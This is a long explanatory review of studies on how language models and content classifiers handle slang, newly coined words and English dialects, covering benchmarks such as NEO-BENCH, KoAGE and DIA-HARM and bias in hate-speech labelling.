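A slang word has to be identified as slang before a program can look it up. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, tested slang detection on subtitles from 100 films, half American and half British. Crowd workers marked the slang, and the researchers kept 2,256 sentences in which at least two of three workers agreed on the exact term. They added 17,512 sentences that all three workers considered free of slang.

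GPT-4, given only instructions, had an F1 of 84.4 for deciding whether a sentence contained slang. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the subtitles, scored 84.2, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 90.1. All three did worse at identifying the exact word, with GPT-4 scoring 64.1, RoBERTa 71.4 and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 77.8. These models are now old, but the results show that detecting slang in a sentence is easier than locating the slang word, which a system must do before it can look the word up in a dictionary.

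Most of the models detected British slang more often than American slang, even though they gave British slang lower probabilities, relative to its plain equivalents, than American slang. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that models flag words as slang when they are rare in the training text, and that American slang is so common there that models process it as ordinary vocabulary.

For example, GPT-3 rated "pissed", in the American sense of angry, about one and a half times as likely as "angry" in a line of film dialogue, but gave only a 39 per cent chance that the line contained slang. BERT rated "pissed" far less likely than "angry" and gave a 70 per cent chance. The model that rated the word less likely was better at detecting it as slang. High detection scores for British slang therefore don't mean that a model understands it, and may even be a sign that it doesn't.

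Sun and colleagues also had models guess whether a sentence came from the United States or Britain. Such guesses could help because a word's meaning can differ between the two countries. For example, "blazing" expresses excellence in American slang and anger in British slang. GPT-4 consistently guessed better than earlier models. GPT-3's accuracy fell much more when the researchers hid the slang word than when they hid another word, which shows that the slang was guiding its guesses. BERT and similar models showed no such pattern. The test's labels are imperfect because they give the country that produced the film, so an American character in a British film counts as British. The researchers also point out a privacy risk, since a model that can identify where slang comes from can reveal something about the person who used it.

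### "Mardy" and "duck" in Derby

Darcie, an AI assistant that answers calls and online questions for Derby City Council in the English Midlands, repeatedly misunderstood the radio presenter Becky Measures, who has a strong Derbyshire accent, according to the BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect*. Hardyal Dhindsa, a councillor, said that it had trouble with words such as "mardy" and "duck", a local term of affection, and that the council was working to teach it local phrases. The reports leave open whether the assistant failed to interpret "mardy" or whether its speech recognition turned the presenter's accent into some other word. Typing the same sentences into the council's website would be a quick way to separate the two causes, since typed text has no accent. Burke (2025), in the DW article *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, dates the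 test call to July 2025. The council had given Darcie a generative AI upgrade about two months earlier, according to its 2026 announcement *councils digital helpers mark three years of success*. The announcement also reports that 54 per cent of Darcie's cases needed no input from staff, but the council doesn't break this figure down by how callers speak, so it doesn't show how well Darcie handles dialect. The assistant's supplier, ICS.AI, has since begun working with dialect researchers on better ways to test such systems, according to the University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects*.

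## Words coined after a model was trained

Llama and Phi may have struggled with "doomscrolling" in the pandemic study because the word was rare, rather than absent, in their training text. To tell rarity from absence, researchers need many new words with known dates. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) introduced the first large English collection of this kind, NEO-BENCH, which holds 2,505 words and phrases that spread around 2020 to 2023.

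### How the researchers found 2,505 new words

The researchers counted word frequencies on Reddit month by month, kept the uncommon words and removed names and misspellings, which left 74,542 candidates. A program then checked how often people had searched for each one on Google between 2010 and 2023, and discarded those whose search history didn't look like that of a new word. The researchers read through the remaining 9,590 and accepted 1,005.

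Counting single words can't find phrases, so they also searched news headlines for patterns such as "___: What is it?" and found another 1,100 terms. The last 400 came from a Twitter bot that posts words when they first appear in the New York Times and from an existing list of slang dictionary entries.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the 2,505 words into three kinds. Lexical neologisms (1,092) name a new thing, as "long covid" does. Morphological neologisms (1,196) combine existing parts, as in "doomscrolling". Semantic neologisms (217) are old words with a new sense, such as "ice", which drivers of electric cars use for petrol and diesel cars that block charging spots. Semantic neologisms are hard to collect because the words were already common. Most of the 2,505 come from American and British sources, so the collection would rarely include a word like "devo".

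### One new word in a sentence

For their first experiment, the researchers took 100 sentences that contained a new word and made a second version of each, replacing the new word with an ordinary one that also made sense there. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL translated both versions into Chinese. The systems translated between 34 and 47 per cent of the original sentences correctly, and between 67 and 73 per cent of the altered ones.

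The rest of the sentence was identical, so the new word must account for the gap of roughly 30 points. But the substitutes were not synonyms, because a new word often has no short synonym. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the word is hard to translate, not because the model failed to understand it. Chinese may have no established equivalent, in which case a human translator would also have to paraphrase.

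In one sentence from the collection, the writer suspects that "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" is harming their mental health. One system's Chinese translation says, roughly, that the doom rolling in the decline of civilization is harming it. The system translated both parts of "doomscrolling" but wrongly made doom the thing that was rolling. The human translator wrote about scrolling through negative news.

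In another test, models had to define 750 terms without any context. One of the terms was "angel shot", which a customer who feels unsafe can order as a code to ask the bartender for help. One model defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream served in a shot glass. The code is useful because it sounds like a drink, so a model that relies on the two familiar words will mistake it for one.

Models also read new senses literally. Zheng and colleagues measured how well models predicted each new word in a passage, compared with 5,000 common words. The models predicted semantic neologisms (existing words with new senses) best, but defined and translated them correctly least often. The model falls back on the usual meaning of "ice", as it does with "sick", because nothing in the input marks the sense as new.

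How often a word had appeared in the training text seems to have mattered more than how the tokeniser split it. The tokeniser of the Llama models cut lexical neologisms into the shortest pieces, averaging 2.4 characters against 3.0 for morphological ones, yet the translation systems handled lexical neologisms best. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a completely new name has to become widespread before anyone can tell it from a meaningless string, whereas people can combine familiar parts endlessly, and many of the resulting words are hardly used.

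### Knowing a word without using it

GPT-4 translated a larger share of sentences well when it passed other tests on the new word, but the difference was smaller than one would hope. The researchers tested it on each of the 100 words from the translation experiment by having it fill a gap with the word, define the word, and judge whether a correct definition was correct. It passed all three tests on 64 words and translated 34 of those 64 sentences well (53 per cent), compared with 12 of the other 36 (33 per cent).

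Some of these failures have nothing to do with new words, since the systems also mistranslated about three in ten of the sentences with ordinary substitutes. The 53 per cent is therefore best compared with about 70 per cent, not 100. With only 64 sentences, the true value of the 53 per cent figure could be anywhere from about 41 to 65 per cent.

The remaining shortfall probably comes from how the tasks differ. A question such as "What is doomscrolling?" directs the model to the word. In a translation, the word is one of perhaps twenty, and the model has to apply its meaning without being asked about it, then find a Chinese phrase for it. Classifying a post is more like translating, because nothing in the task singles out the new word.

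### Before and after the cutoff

The models in NEO-BENCH are now old, and the most detailed recent evidence comes from Korean. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. They collected 4,271 new Korean words from newspapers, chat messages, video comments and other sources, and dated each word by the earliest use they could find. They could then score each model separately on words from before and after its cutoff.

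The models had to define 2,504 words, all from 2020 or later, in one sentence each. Kim and colleagues told the models to answer "don't know" for unfamiliar words, and counted that answer as a failure. A language model from a different company compared each answer with a reference definition, and only an exact match in meaning counted as correct. A human expert who checked 150 of these judgments agreed with the model 89 per cent of the time on whether a definition matched exactly.

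The researchers then repeated the test on 1,819 of the words, this time adding one real example sentence for each word. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions. Proprietary models run only on their company's servers, while anyone can download an open-weight model.

| Model | Cutoff | Word alone: older words | Word alone: newer words | With a sentence: older words | With a sentence: newer words |
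|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | 51.2 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Feb 2026 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Average, 13 proprietary models | | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Average, 8 open-weight models | | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

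Models can define some words coined after their cutoff, mostly those whose parts reveal the meaning. Proprietary models defined 19.5 per cent of the most transparent newer words but only 1.9 per cent of the least transparent. Abbreviations are among the hardest. *Gapbunssa*, for instance, means a sudden awkward silence and keeps just one syllable from each of three Korean words. Models defined a smaller share of colloquial words than of official or institutional terms, and about half of the colloquial words in the collection are abbreviations or blends.

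These figures may understate what the models can do, because Kim and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting. The scores for the newest models are also imprecise. Only 82 words were newer than GPT-5.6 sol's cutoff, so its score has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Kim and colleagues give no similar figures for English. The English collections they list for comparison all date from 2024. Their collecting program found 210 new words in Reddit comments and 160 in English-language news, but they tested no models on these words. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test, covers 4,759 words and 18 models. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.74 per cent of the words, but the results are not split by training cutoff. English scores may well be higher than Korean ones because models train on far more English text.

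### Why an older word can still be unknown

The table also shows that models fail on many words that predate their cutoff. The next table covers the words that the researchers collected from the web. It gives the percentage that four models defined from the word alone, by the year of the word's first known use.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 37 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
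| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 75 | 74 | 62 | 35 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | 58 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Feb 2026 | 69 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 26 |

Claude Sonnet 5 defined only 30 per cent of the words from 2024, although all of them were at least a year old at its training cutoff. GPT-4o defined 7 per cent of the words from 2022.

Kim and colleagues highlight five models that each defined between 13 and 30 per cent of the words from the year of their own cutoff. They treat this as a regularity, but five other models with published cutoffs scored between 0.5 and 12 per cent, so 30 per cent looks more like an upper limit. A cutoff year also includes words coined before and after the cutoff. Gemini 3 Flash's cutoff was in January 2025, so it could hardly have learned most of that year's words.

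The main reason for the gradual decline is that a new word takes time to spread. Suppose people use a word 100 times in its first month, 200 times in its second, and so on. They will have used it 600 times after three months and 7,800 times after a year, and the training text includes only some of those uses. A word that is three months old at the cutoff therefore has little effect on the model.

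Kim and colleagues' text collection fits this account. Words up to a year old at the cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Among words of the same age, those with more mentions were easier for the models. After the researchers controlled for the number of mentions, the models still did about 3.5 points better for each additional year of a word's age. That may be because the collection is only a rough guide to what the companies trained on.

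In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean newspapers between mid-2019 and mid-2024. Most of the models came out after most of the words, so the researchers similarly argue that training cutoffs alone can't explain the low scores, and that the words' rarity probably contributes.

These results support rarity as the reason why Llama and Phi struggled with "doomscrolling".

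### Later cutoffs

Training on newer text helps with words that have had time to spread. GPT-4o defined 37 per cent of the web-collected words from 2020, and GPT-5.6 sol defined 69 per cent. Some of that gain must come from other improvements, since a later cutoff does not guarantee a better vocabulary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the latest cutoff in the test, March 2026, but defined only 32.9 per cent of the words from before its cutoff, compared with 64.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

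A later cutoff helps much less with the newest words. GPT-5.6 sol's cutoff was thirteen months after Gemini 3 Flash's, yet each defined 26 per cent of the words from 2026. People coin more words while a company is training and releasing a model.

### One sentence of use, or a web search

A simpler remedy is to put a sentence that uses the word into the prompt. One such sentence raised the share of newer words that proprietary models defined correctly from 11.1 to 31.2 per cent. In *KoNeoBench*, which gives partial credit, a usage example raised the average definition score from 5.93 to 7.18 out of 10 and narrowed the gap between older and newer words.

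For a sentence to help a model understand a new word, it has to contain the right clues, and the model has to be able to use them. One sentence raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on newer words by about 30 points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's by only 5.

Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web. They tested each model on 46 to 55 words coined after its training cutoff, and the table shows the percentage of those words that it defined correctly.

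| Model | Word alone | One sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped most, but for nine of the 46 words that were new to all three models, no model found an exact definition by searching. At least one model could define two of those nine from a usage sentence, so the two remedies can complement each other.

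These conditions favoured search. The researchers dated many of the words by finding them on Korean news sites and blogs, so the words were certain to have appeared somewhere on the web. Slang that people use mainly in private chats may not appear there at all. The models were also given the exact word to look up, whereas nothing would prompt a search if a classifier mistook "angel shot" for a drink.

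### Hiding the word to find its meaning

If no definition exists, a model has to infer a word's meaning from the surrounding text. *SLANG* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for this called FOCUS. An invented example makes its four stages easier to follow: "After two hours of doomscrolling on Twitter, Maya couldn't sleep."

1. The model receives the sentence and the word and explains what the word means.
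2. The program hides the word. The model now has to suggest what could fill the gap, such as "arguing" or "reading bad news".
3. With the word still hidden, the program also replaces some of the other details, perhaps turning Maya into Tom and Twitter into Reddit. The model interprets the sentence again, which should keep its answer from depending on a particular name.
4. The model compares its three answers and combines them into one definition.

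Hiding the word should help most when a familiar word has a new sense. While "ice" is visible, its usual meaning influences how the model reads the whole sentence. Hiding it leaves only the context, as when Carpenter and colleagues replaced drug names with Pokémon names.

Mei and colleagues tested the procedure on 408 phrases that users had added to Urban Dictionary after January 2022, nine months after the cutoff of the GPT-4 version they used. GPT-4's accuracy was 47.2 per cent when they asked only for the meaning, 79.3 per cent when they asked it to reason step by step, and 88.2 per cent with the four stages. The corresponding figures for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model were 43.1, 68.5 and 76.0 per cent.

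They also gave each phrase a false meaning and had GPT-4 write new sentences to match, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering the phrase. On these sentences, GPT-4 scored 21.0, 62.6 and 84.9 per cent. The procedure had a bigger advantage over step-by-step reasoning when the model couldn't rely on memory, as its design would suggest.

However, 88.2 per cent is not comparable with the Korean scores. Mei and colleagues counted a definition as correct if its embedding had a similarity above 0.7 to that of the reference definition. A wrong definition can pass this test if it is on the right topic. The usage examples were also unusually clear, since people write dictionary examples to show what a word means.

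The procedure did less well on ordinary posts. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with an average of 31 social media posts for each. FOCUS was the best existing method they tried, but GPT-4 rated the accuracy of its definitions with GPT-4o at only 2.95 out of 5. Without any posts, GPT-4o scored 2.05.

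Huang and colleagues then separated the buzzwords that GPT-4o could define without help from those it couldn't. FOCUS scored 3.60 on the first group and 2.64 on the second, where help was most needed. Their own method, which has the model consider six aspects of a word, such as its grammar and the speaker's intention, raised the overall score only from 2.95 to 3.04.

Many real posts that contain a new word give no hint of its meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "gutlessness fee", an expression workers use to complain that their pay is too low for the effort they put in. A post that asks "What is the gutlessness fee?" doesn't help explain it. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, FOCUS scored 2.64 when it had all the posts for a word, 2.28 when it had ten at random, and 2.58 when it had the ten that a program chose as most promising. But it is hard to judge whether a post illustrates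 a word's meaning without already knowing that meaning.

### From definitions to labels

None of these researchers had models label the mood or harmfulness of posts, and a model's score for defining words can't be converted directly into a classifier's error rate.

Definition tests are in one respect harder than classification, because a classifier receives the whole post and often doesn't need the new word. In the mistranslated "doomscrolling" sentence, something was still harming the writer's mental health, so a classifier that misread the word the same way would probably still have labelled the post negative. Kim and colleagues also had models choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence. Proprietary models chose correctly 86 per cent of the time on words they had been unable to define.

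The tests are too lenient in another respect, because the researchers point to the word and ask about it. GPT-4's translations show that a model can pass such a test and still mishandle the word in a sentence. The danger is greatest when the wrong reading also makes sense. A program that looks for people at risk could easily miss "Ordered an angel shot, bartender was amazing", since it reads like a cheerful post about a night out.

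Lee and colleagues came closest to a classification test when they had models assign each of the Korean newspaper words to one of 16 subjects, such as health or education. The nine models averaged 37.0 per cent from the word alone and 50.7 per cent with a usage example. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 53.3 and 62.5 per cent, although every word had appeared in the newspapers by mid-2024. Some of these errors may come from overlapping categories, since the list includes both "life" and "social life". A model can also often guess a word's subject without knowing whether the writer is pleased or upset.

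Errors on new words would hardly change an overall accuracy score. If 1 per cent of posts depend on a recent coinage and accuracy on those posts drops from 90 to 45 per cent, overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point.

Developers could use paired sentences like Zheng and colleagues' to measure how new words affect a classifier. They could run the same posts through it twice, once with "doomscrolling" and once with "reading bad news for hours", and count how often the label changes. Classifiers built on older models such as BERT would be the most useful to test first, because those models' pretraining text predates nearly every word in NEO-BENCH.

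## Detecting harmful content in fifty English dialects and in teenage slang

Running the same text through a classifier in two wordings is also a good way to test how well it handles dialect. In 2026, researchers did this with true and false claims in fifty varieties of English to test programs that screen for harmful content.

Such a program can flag a harmless post, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful posts it misses.

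A false positive harms the writer, because the platform may hide the post or suspend the account. People whose dialect the program often flags are therefore heard less on the platform. False negatives expose readers to harmful posts, such as an insult aimed at one of them or a false claim about a vaccine. People who write in a dialect also read much of what others write in it, so both kinds of error can harm the same community.

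If a platform removes posts with a predicted probability of harm above 0.5 instead of 0.9, it catches more harmful posts but also removes more harmless ones. An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier mostly misses harmful posts in a dialect or mostly flags harmless ones.

### Offensive labels on African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers had used to train hate-speech classifiers. Crowd workers had labelled the roughly 25,000 tweets in one collection as "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and the roughly 100,000 in the other as "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36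 with "abusive" in the larger one.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes separately for African American English and "white-aligned" English, the variety that the program associated with white Americans. For each label, the table gives the percentage of tweets that wrongly received it, out of those the crowd workers had labeled differently.

| Collection | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
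|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "offensive" | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| 25,000 tweets | "none" | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 tweets | "abusive" | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 tweets | "none" | 4.2 | 30.5 |

The 46.3 per cent may include some harmful tweets that crowd workers had labelled hate speech. Even so, the difference between the two groups is very large, and it is reversed for the label "none". The classifiers were too strict with one variety and too lenient with the other.

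Accuracy did not reflect this. In the smaller collection, it was higher for African American English (94.3 per cent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 per cent), probably because most of the African American English tweets were labelled "offensive" and the classifier often assigned that label.

Sap and colleagues also give examples from Perspective, a publicly available toxicity detector. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English, and speakers don't consider the first one toxic. The pandemic classifier made a similar mistake with "gutted".

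To test whether the labels were at fault, the researchers had new crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its probable dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1 per cent among those who saw the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those asked to consider race.

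Part of the bias therefore came from annotators who judged an unfamiliar dialect by the norms of their own. Three-quarters of the workers in the experiment described themselves as white. The labels are probably not the only cause, because the smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which also finds harmless uses of those terms. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have avoided the answer "offensive" so as not to seem prejudiced.

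*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reported the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter collections. It also cited earlier work in which language identification programs were more likely to classify African American English as not English.

### Converting sentences by rule

Groups of real tweets can be hard to compare because they may differ in topic as well as dialect. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using a program that converts Standard American English into 50 dialects. The program's 189 rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded the grammatical features of varieties of English and how common each feature is.

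One rule produces a passive typical of Colloquial Singapore English. To convert "The boy was scolded by the teacher", the program first analyses the sentence's grammar. It then combines the subject ("the boy"), "give", the person who did the scolding ("the teacher") and the plain form of the verb, in that order, to produce "The boy give the teacher scold."

The program applies a rule every time if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60 per cent of the time if it is moderately common, 30 per cent if it is rare, and never if the atlas doesn't record it there. The conversion should not change the meaning, so researchers can keep the original label, such as "false" for a false claim about flu.

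Native speakers of ten dialects checked 92 of the rules. They judged 74 of these correct more than 95 per cent of the time, and all 92 correct at least 81 per cent of the time. But errors add up when several rules change the same sentence. The speakers accepted 82.7 per cent of the converted questions from a reading test in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans, but only 66.1 per cent in Indian English.

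On that reading test, RoBERTa's F1 was 81.8 in Standard American English and 68.8 in converted Singapore English. In Indian English it was 76.1 on the raw conversions and 77.7 after native speakers corrected them. More than a quarter of the apparent drop for Indian English therefore came from conversion errors rather than the dialect.

### True and false claims in fifty dialects

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used this program to test disinformation detectors, which label a text "real" or "fake". They took texts from nine existing collections of claims about politics, health and rumours on social media, and converted about 4,200 into each dialect. Automatic checks removed unchanged and badly garbled texts, leaving 194,960.

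They tested 16 detectors. Ten were fine-tuned: three older networks and seven encoder models, including BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual mDeBERTa. The other six were chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, given only an instruction. The table gives F1 scores on human-written texts for one chat model and for three fine-tuned detectors trained only on Standard American English. Of those three, only dEFEND is one of the older networks.

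| Dialect | BERT | mDeBERTa | dEFEND | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 87.3 |
| Chicano | 96.9 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 90.8 |
| Southeast England | 97.0 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 86.1 |
| Australian | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Indian | 96.7 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 74.1 |
| Rural African American | 96.2 | 96.6 | 84.4 | 59.0 |
| Everyday Fiji English | 95.8 | 96.6 | 81.2 | 29.2 |
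| Average of 50 dialects | 96.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 67.2 |

Nine of the ten fine-tuned detectors lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points on average. The tenth, a version of BERT pretrained on tweets about COVID-19, gained 11.4. Lucas and colleagues attribute the gain to a mismatch between its pretraining and the news articles, but that mismatch should have affected the converted articles too. An error in its score of 85.9 on Standard American English seems a more likely explanation.

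The encoder models' loss is small and may not be mainly due to dialect. The rules barely changed the texts for Southeast England, yet BERT scored 1.1 points lower on them than on the originals, compared with an average loss of 1.5 points. Some other difference between the two sets of test texts could explain most of the loss.

The older networks give clearer evidence. dEFEND did slightly better than its baseline on the mildest conversions but lost 13 to 16 points on rural African American and everyday Fiji English, where the rules change far more. Lucas and colleagues argue that detectors of human-written disinformation rely on style, which the conversion disrupts. This is plausible, because a program can't tell from wording alone whether a claim about a vaccine is true, so classifiers that score 98 have probably learned something else.

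Texts written by AI were easier for the detectors. When trained and tested only on these, they gained 0.4 to 1.9 points on the converted versions. But when the researchers mixed human and AI texts, RoBERTa lost about 20 points and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa lost about 33.

### Chat models

The six chat models did much worse than the fine-tuned detectors, with average scores from 0.2 to 78.3. The smallest Llama model failed to answer "real" or "fake" 98 per cent of the time and usually wrote a long explanation instead. It scored only 2.1 on Standard American English, so its failure had little to do with dialect.

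Several of the other figures are hard to believe. Llama 3.1 scored 59.0 on rural African American English but 41.9 on colloquial American English, which is close to standard American English. Mistral, the best chat model, has an average F1 of 78.3 in one table and a false negative rate of 99.3 per cent in another. The researchers say they used macro-averaged F1, on which a model that misses nearly every false claim can score at most about 51.

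The researchers also tried different instructions with three small models. Adding two worked examples in Standard American English raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 18.1 to 62.3, but the same examples in the dialect being tested raised it only to 23.8. The scores for single dialects are all simple fractions, such as 8/13 and 2/7, which suggests about ten test texts per dialect, too few to conclude that dialect examples are worse.

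### False alarms or missed falsehoods

*DIA-HARM* gives conflicting accounts of whether dialect leads to more false positives or more false negatives. By error rate, the fine-tuned detectors mostly became worse at catching false claims, with the false negative rate rising by an average of 1.4 points and the false positive rate by 0.6. But among texts that a detector labelled correctly in Standard American English and wrongly in a dialect, the paper counts 27,020 false positives and only 4,169 false negatives.

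The error rates for dEFEND average about 1 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, but the count gives it 6,094 false positives and 219 false negatives. With about 4,200 texts in each of 50 dialects, a 1 per cent rate would produce at most about 2,100 false positives. Among the other detectors too, those with the highest false positive rates have the most false negatives in the count.

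The simplest explanation is that somebody swapped the two labels in one of the analyses. The examples printed with the count match its labels. They include a false claim about flu shots that one detector missed and a sensible remark about vaccine safety that another flagged. If the count is right, the main harm is false alarms, as in the 2019 study, and rural African American English has the second most of them among the fifty dialects. Lucas and colleagues describe some of their error rates as estimates that still need to be recalculated.

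The detector gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.95 in 81.4 per cent of the false positives and 75.5 per cent of the false negatives, so moving the threshold would correct few of these errors.

Lucas and colleagues also found that tweets made up a third of the test data but 71.7 per cent of the false positives. In a short text, a few dialect features account for a larger share of the classifier's input.

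### Grammar without slang

None of the rules would turn "devastated" into "devo" or "very disappointed" into "gutted". Ziems and colleagues say they don't focus on vocabulary, because it doesn't follow general rules and many dialects lack text collections to learn it from. They also limited their work to varieties that share most of their vocabulary with Standard American English.

A few of the changes do involve words, such as "finna" for "will" in African American English. *DADA* (2023) lists an earlier set of rules for that dialect, including a broader vocabulary rule that altered 331,784 training examples, compared with 78,157 for a rule that drops auxiliary verbs. A vocabulary rule can affect far more sentences than a typical grammar rule, and *DIA-HARM* has no equivalent for most of its dialects.

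The objection is largely right. *DIA-HARM* tests unfamiliar grammar, and its small performance losses don't show that classifiers can interpret the regional slang found in real Australian, British and Indian comments. The choice of task matters too, since insults and expressions of distress often depend on slang, which a false health claim doesn't need.

Lucas and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the harm, since real dialect writing adds slang to the grammar. Ziems and colleagues regard scores on converted text as a lower bound on performance, which implies that real text should be easier. Both views are partly right, because the conversion leaves out slang but also adds more dialect grammar than many people use and sometimes damages the sentence. For example, "I voted with Trump on trade" became "She voted Trump trade" in the Channel Islands version. By the researchers' own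 automatic measure, only about a fifth of the changes to human-written texts matched a documented feature of the dialect.

A similar program that replaced standard words with regional ones, using a checked slang dictionary, could test vocabulary in the same way.

### What Lucas and colleagues recommend

The best-supported advice is to test a detector on many dialects before using it, set a minimum score for each family of dialects, and repeat the tests after retraining. An average score across dialects would have hidden dEFEND's losses on Fiji English. Scores also depend on the quality of the converted text, so developers should include real posts in the tests when they have them.

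The researchers also recommend fine-tuning on varied dialects and leaving out Standard American English. Fine-tuning on dialect text raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.3 to 97.1, but BERT's fell from 97.2 to 96.9 and dEFEND's from 94.8 to 88.6. When the researchers added Standard American English, dEFEND's reported false positive rate rose by 43.5 points. A developer would need to check both the false positive and false negative rates after such training, even if F1 improves.

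The advice to prefer multilingual encoders rests mainly on mDeBERTa's results. Trained on a single dialect and tested on the other 49, mDeBERTa averaged 97.2. XLM-RoBERTa is also multilingual but averaged 39.8, the lowest score reported in that test. The abstract wrongly describes XLM-RoBERTa as monolingual. On human-written texts, mDeBERTa and the English-only BERT both lost 1.5 points.

Lucas and colleagues advise against using chat models without fine-tuning. Their results support this for small models given a one-word task. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from their results about the much larger models that companies offer in late 2026.

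### Generation Alpha

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) examined how well AI systems interpret the way Generation Alpha, the people born between 2010 and 2024, communicates online, with a focus on slang. The study compared four language models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) with children, parents and professional moderators, testing whether they understood the phrases, recognised the context of a comment and identified possible safety risks. Manisha Mehta was about to start ninth grade when she presented the work, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*.

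The phrase "let him cook", roughly "let him get on with it", can be supportive or mocking, and AI programs can't tell which is intended, according to Movieguide's *The Surprising Reason AI Models Can’t Understand Gen Alpha’s Slang*. With "smack", the rest of the sentence usually shows whether the writer means the drug or the slap, but "let him cook" can be the whole comment in both senses. It might be praise under a video of a skilful goal and ridicule under a clip of a boy embarrassing himself. A classifier that receives only the comment can't tell the two apart, even if it knows both meanings. It would need the video's description, the earlier comments or some record of how the people involved treat one another.

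In the abstract of *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia write that this language often hides harmful interactions from human moderators and automated systems. If moderators mistake mockery for praise and mark it harmless, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to let it through. In the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, annotators unfamiliar with a dialect marked harmless tweets as harmful, and the classifiers learned to do the same.

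Mehta and Giunchiglia recommend that AI systems support human moderation of this material, because its meaning depends heavily on context and changes quickly. Human reviewers help only if they know the slang. Platforms could ask young people who use it to explain or label a sample of comments, then measure how often their moderators and classifiers disagree with those labels.

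## Training on dialect text and on artificially altered English

Better labels improve a classifier's training examples, but the underlying language model may still have learned little of the dialect in pretraining. The usual remedy is to train the model further on text in that dialect. It is hard to tell from real posts how much text this training needs and which errors it corrects, because one comment can combine unusual spelling, regional grammar and slang. To avoid this problem, Srivastava and Chiang altered ordinary English in one way at a time and measured how well a model adapted.

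### Nine altered versions of English

The researchers altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, grouped by whether they changed spelling, token boundaries, parts of words or whole words. The spelling changes are like writing "dese" for "these", but more severe. The word replacements imitate a word's meaning narrowing or reversing, as when "sick" became praise.

They fine-tuned BERT and a multilingual version of BERT on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 altered sentences (about 5,000, 49,000 or 486,000 words). During training, they hid one word in each sentence and had the model fill the gap. BERT learned the same task in pretraining, so the models only had to adapt to the altered English. The test used 931 sentences from other articles. The table gives the percentage of hidden tokens that BERT's top guess got right.

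| Group | Alteration | Example | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary English | "boots" | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| Spelling | Swap similar consonants | "poodz" | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Spelling | Move each letter one place along the alphabet | "cpput" | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
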